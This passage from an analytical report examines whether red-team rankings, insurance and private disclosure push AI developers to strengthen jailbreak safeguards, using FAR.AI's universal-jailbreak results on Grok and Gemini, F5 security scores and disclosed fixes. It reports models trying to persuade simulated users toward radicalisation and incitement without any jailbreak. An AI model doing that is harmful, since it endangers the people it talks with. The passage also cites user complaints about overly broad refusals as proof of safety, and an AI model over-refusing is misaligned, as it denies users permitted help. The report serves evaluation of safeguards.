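Mowshowitz also notes that the filing covers Fable's data-retention problems, so investors read about the commercial drawbacks of a safeguard whose benefits are very hard to put in a financial statement.

Insurers have a more direct reason to read red-teaming reports, since they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer whose safeguards had held up in testing, and the developer would then save money through robustness that no customer had noticed. However, the prospectus warns that an AI catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, is able to cover.

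Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being liable for $50 billion of damage from a jailbreak, but can buy only $500 million of insurance cover. Safeguards that halve the chance would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year but reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $250,000. Even if the insurer understood the tests perfectly, the developer's discount would be about 1 percent of the expected harm prevented. The numbers are invented, but any limit on cover has this effect when the possible damage is far above it. Insurers are therefore more likely to reward protection against ordinary frauds and break-ins than against the attacks that FAR.AI tests for.

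### Did the badly ranked developers improve?

Google and xAI did worst in FAR.AI's July ranking. Neither appears to have replied in public, although a reply may have gone unreported. Timm and colleagues had shown both companies the results before publication, so they could respond privately. Silence is reasonable for a company whose customers haven't asked about the result, since a public rebuttal would make more of them aware of it.

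A change to a developer's safeguards would matter more than a statement from the developer. Timm and colleagues happened to test two successive versions of Grok. The number of expert-chosen attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten against Grok 4.3 to none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The improvement in biology is probably real. If the two models had been equally vulnerable to attack, an attack that worked on only one of them would have been as likely to work on the newer model as the older one, and the chance of all ten working only on the older model would be about 1 in 1,000. The ten attacks may be variations on fewer ideas, which would make this evidence weaker.

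The grading is another reason for caution, because the graders missed about a third of real successes in biology, the worst rate for any domain. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, even an attack that always worked would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. Ten attacks did cross it on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't have been that even. Because the same graders judged both models, the drop from ten to zero is better evidence than the zero alone.

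Any changes xAI made between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 were not a response to the published ranking, which appeared on July 29. FAR.AI had tested Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29 and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13. The comparison also does not suggest that private warnings had much effect on xAI. Barton-Cooper had emailed the company about a chemical-weapons jailbreak nine months earlier, but chemistry was one of the domains where Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3.

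Google's safeguards also changed before the ranking. SecureBio found the rise in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals while preparing a paper that came out in July. At first the model declined hazardous requests in its own words, but by the later run almost all refusals were automatic blocks by a classifier. The classifier looks like a new layer of protection, which is one of FAR.AI's recommendations, and Google apparently added it without waiting for a public ranking. A newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, was still easier to break than OpenAI's latest models in Gray Swan's November tests. Because those tests differ from FAR.AI's, they can't show whether Google had improved since July.

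Later versions of Grok look far better on F5's security index, but the history of those scores makes the improvement difficult to trust.

| Model | When F5 reported the score | CASI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 89.61 |
| Grok 4.3 | July 2026 | 16.25 |
| Grok 4.3 | August 2026 | 70.28 |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | 45.20 |
| Grok 4.7 High | November 2026 | 93.31 |

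In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 the lowest score of the latest flagship models. In August, F5 quoted a score 54 points higher for a model of the same name. F5 may have changed its test, or xAI may have strengthened the model while it was on sale. Grok 4.5 scored 29 points above the July score for Grok 4.3 and 25 points below the August one, so whether it was an improvement depends on which score is used.

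By November, F5 Labs ranked Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. xAI had come last in the summer, but its rise is weak evidence that developers respond to rankings, because Grok 4.20 had also scored well in April, before the published criticism. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous biology prompts were also falling while it did well on F5's index. Repeating FAR.AI's test with the same attacks on a later Grok would provide much better evidence, though xAI might have prepared for those attacks in particular.

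### When the tester tells the developer first

FAR.AI has stronger evidence that developers respond when it reports a problem to them directly. In 2025 it tested whether leading models would try to persuade simulated users on harmful topics such as radicalisation and incitement. Many of the released models did so without a jailbreak. FAR.AI reported this to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and later found far fewer attempts by an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro and by the new GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In some cases the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points.

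FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) says the organization's disclosures and its testing of GPT-5 led to fixes at OpenAI and Google. That is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Two of the three improved models were new, and developers change a great deal between models. The companies may already have been working on persuasion, or may have trained their models to refuse more requests of every kind. Anthropic's new model improved too, although the newsletter doesn't claim that FAR.AI's work led to that. FAR.AI also had a reason to present its work as effective, since it asks for donations in the same newsletter.

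Gemini is the most persuasive of the three cases because the model's name stayed the same, so fewer other things are likely to have changed. To separate the effect of disclosure from general progress, a tester could find several weaknesses of similar severity, report a random half, and retest them all a few weeks later before reporting the rest. If the reported weaknesses improved much more, disclosure would be the obvious explanation. Delaying the other reports would be irresponsible for a weapons jailbreak but might be acceptable for milder faults.

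Cause and effect are clearer in another case from the same newsletter. FAR.AI found a way past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards against misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI dealt with the weakness before release. As in OpenAI's work with AISI, a specific fault quickly led to a specific repair.

These repairs show that results can matter to the people who build the model, but they don't demonstrate a reputational effect, because the companies made them before the public knew of the fault. Whether results do matter depends heavily on the company. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution, without naming either company, that one developer treats a severe universal jailbreak as a top-priority emergency, while another has answered a comparable report with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap."

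If private reports only influence companies that already care, a public ranking might be most useful for putting pressure on the rest. Staff who want better safeguards could show it to their managers, and engineers elsewhere could see which company has fallen behind. This kind of peer pressure is plausible, but xAI's and Google's records so far provide no clear example of it.

### Who advertises outside tests

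Developers seem to think somebody values outside testing, because they quote it. Anthropic cited the 1,000 hours of its bug bounty in Fable 5's launch announcement, and the technology site Dataconomy repeated the figure. The same article mentioned the 30-day retention rule and reported that the system handed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A prospective customer could check those two points against its own needs, but had to take the 1,000 hours on trust.

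OpenAI quotes AISI and private testers in its system cards, so both companies whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks cite outside testers. Google's and xAI's launch documents would show whether only well-ranked developers do this. The ranking can't have started the practice, because both companies were already describing their work with government testers in 2025.

Anthropic made its most forceful use of outside tests when addressing the government. In its statement on the June order, it cited thousands of hours of red-teaming before the launch and wrote that the tests had shown Fable's safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any previously released model. It also wrote that the safeguards were so strong that many users had complained they were too broad. It offered these complaints as proof of quality, presumably because officials could verify them more easily than the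 robustness itself. In the same statement, Anthropic admitted that the retention rule had hurt it with customers, and it later changed that rule, which buyers could see.
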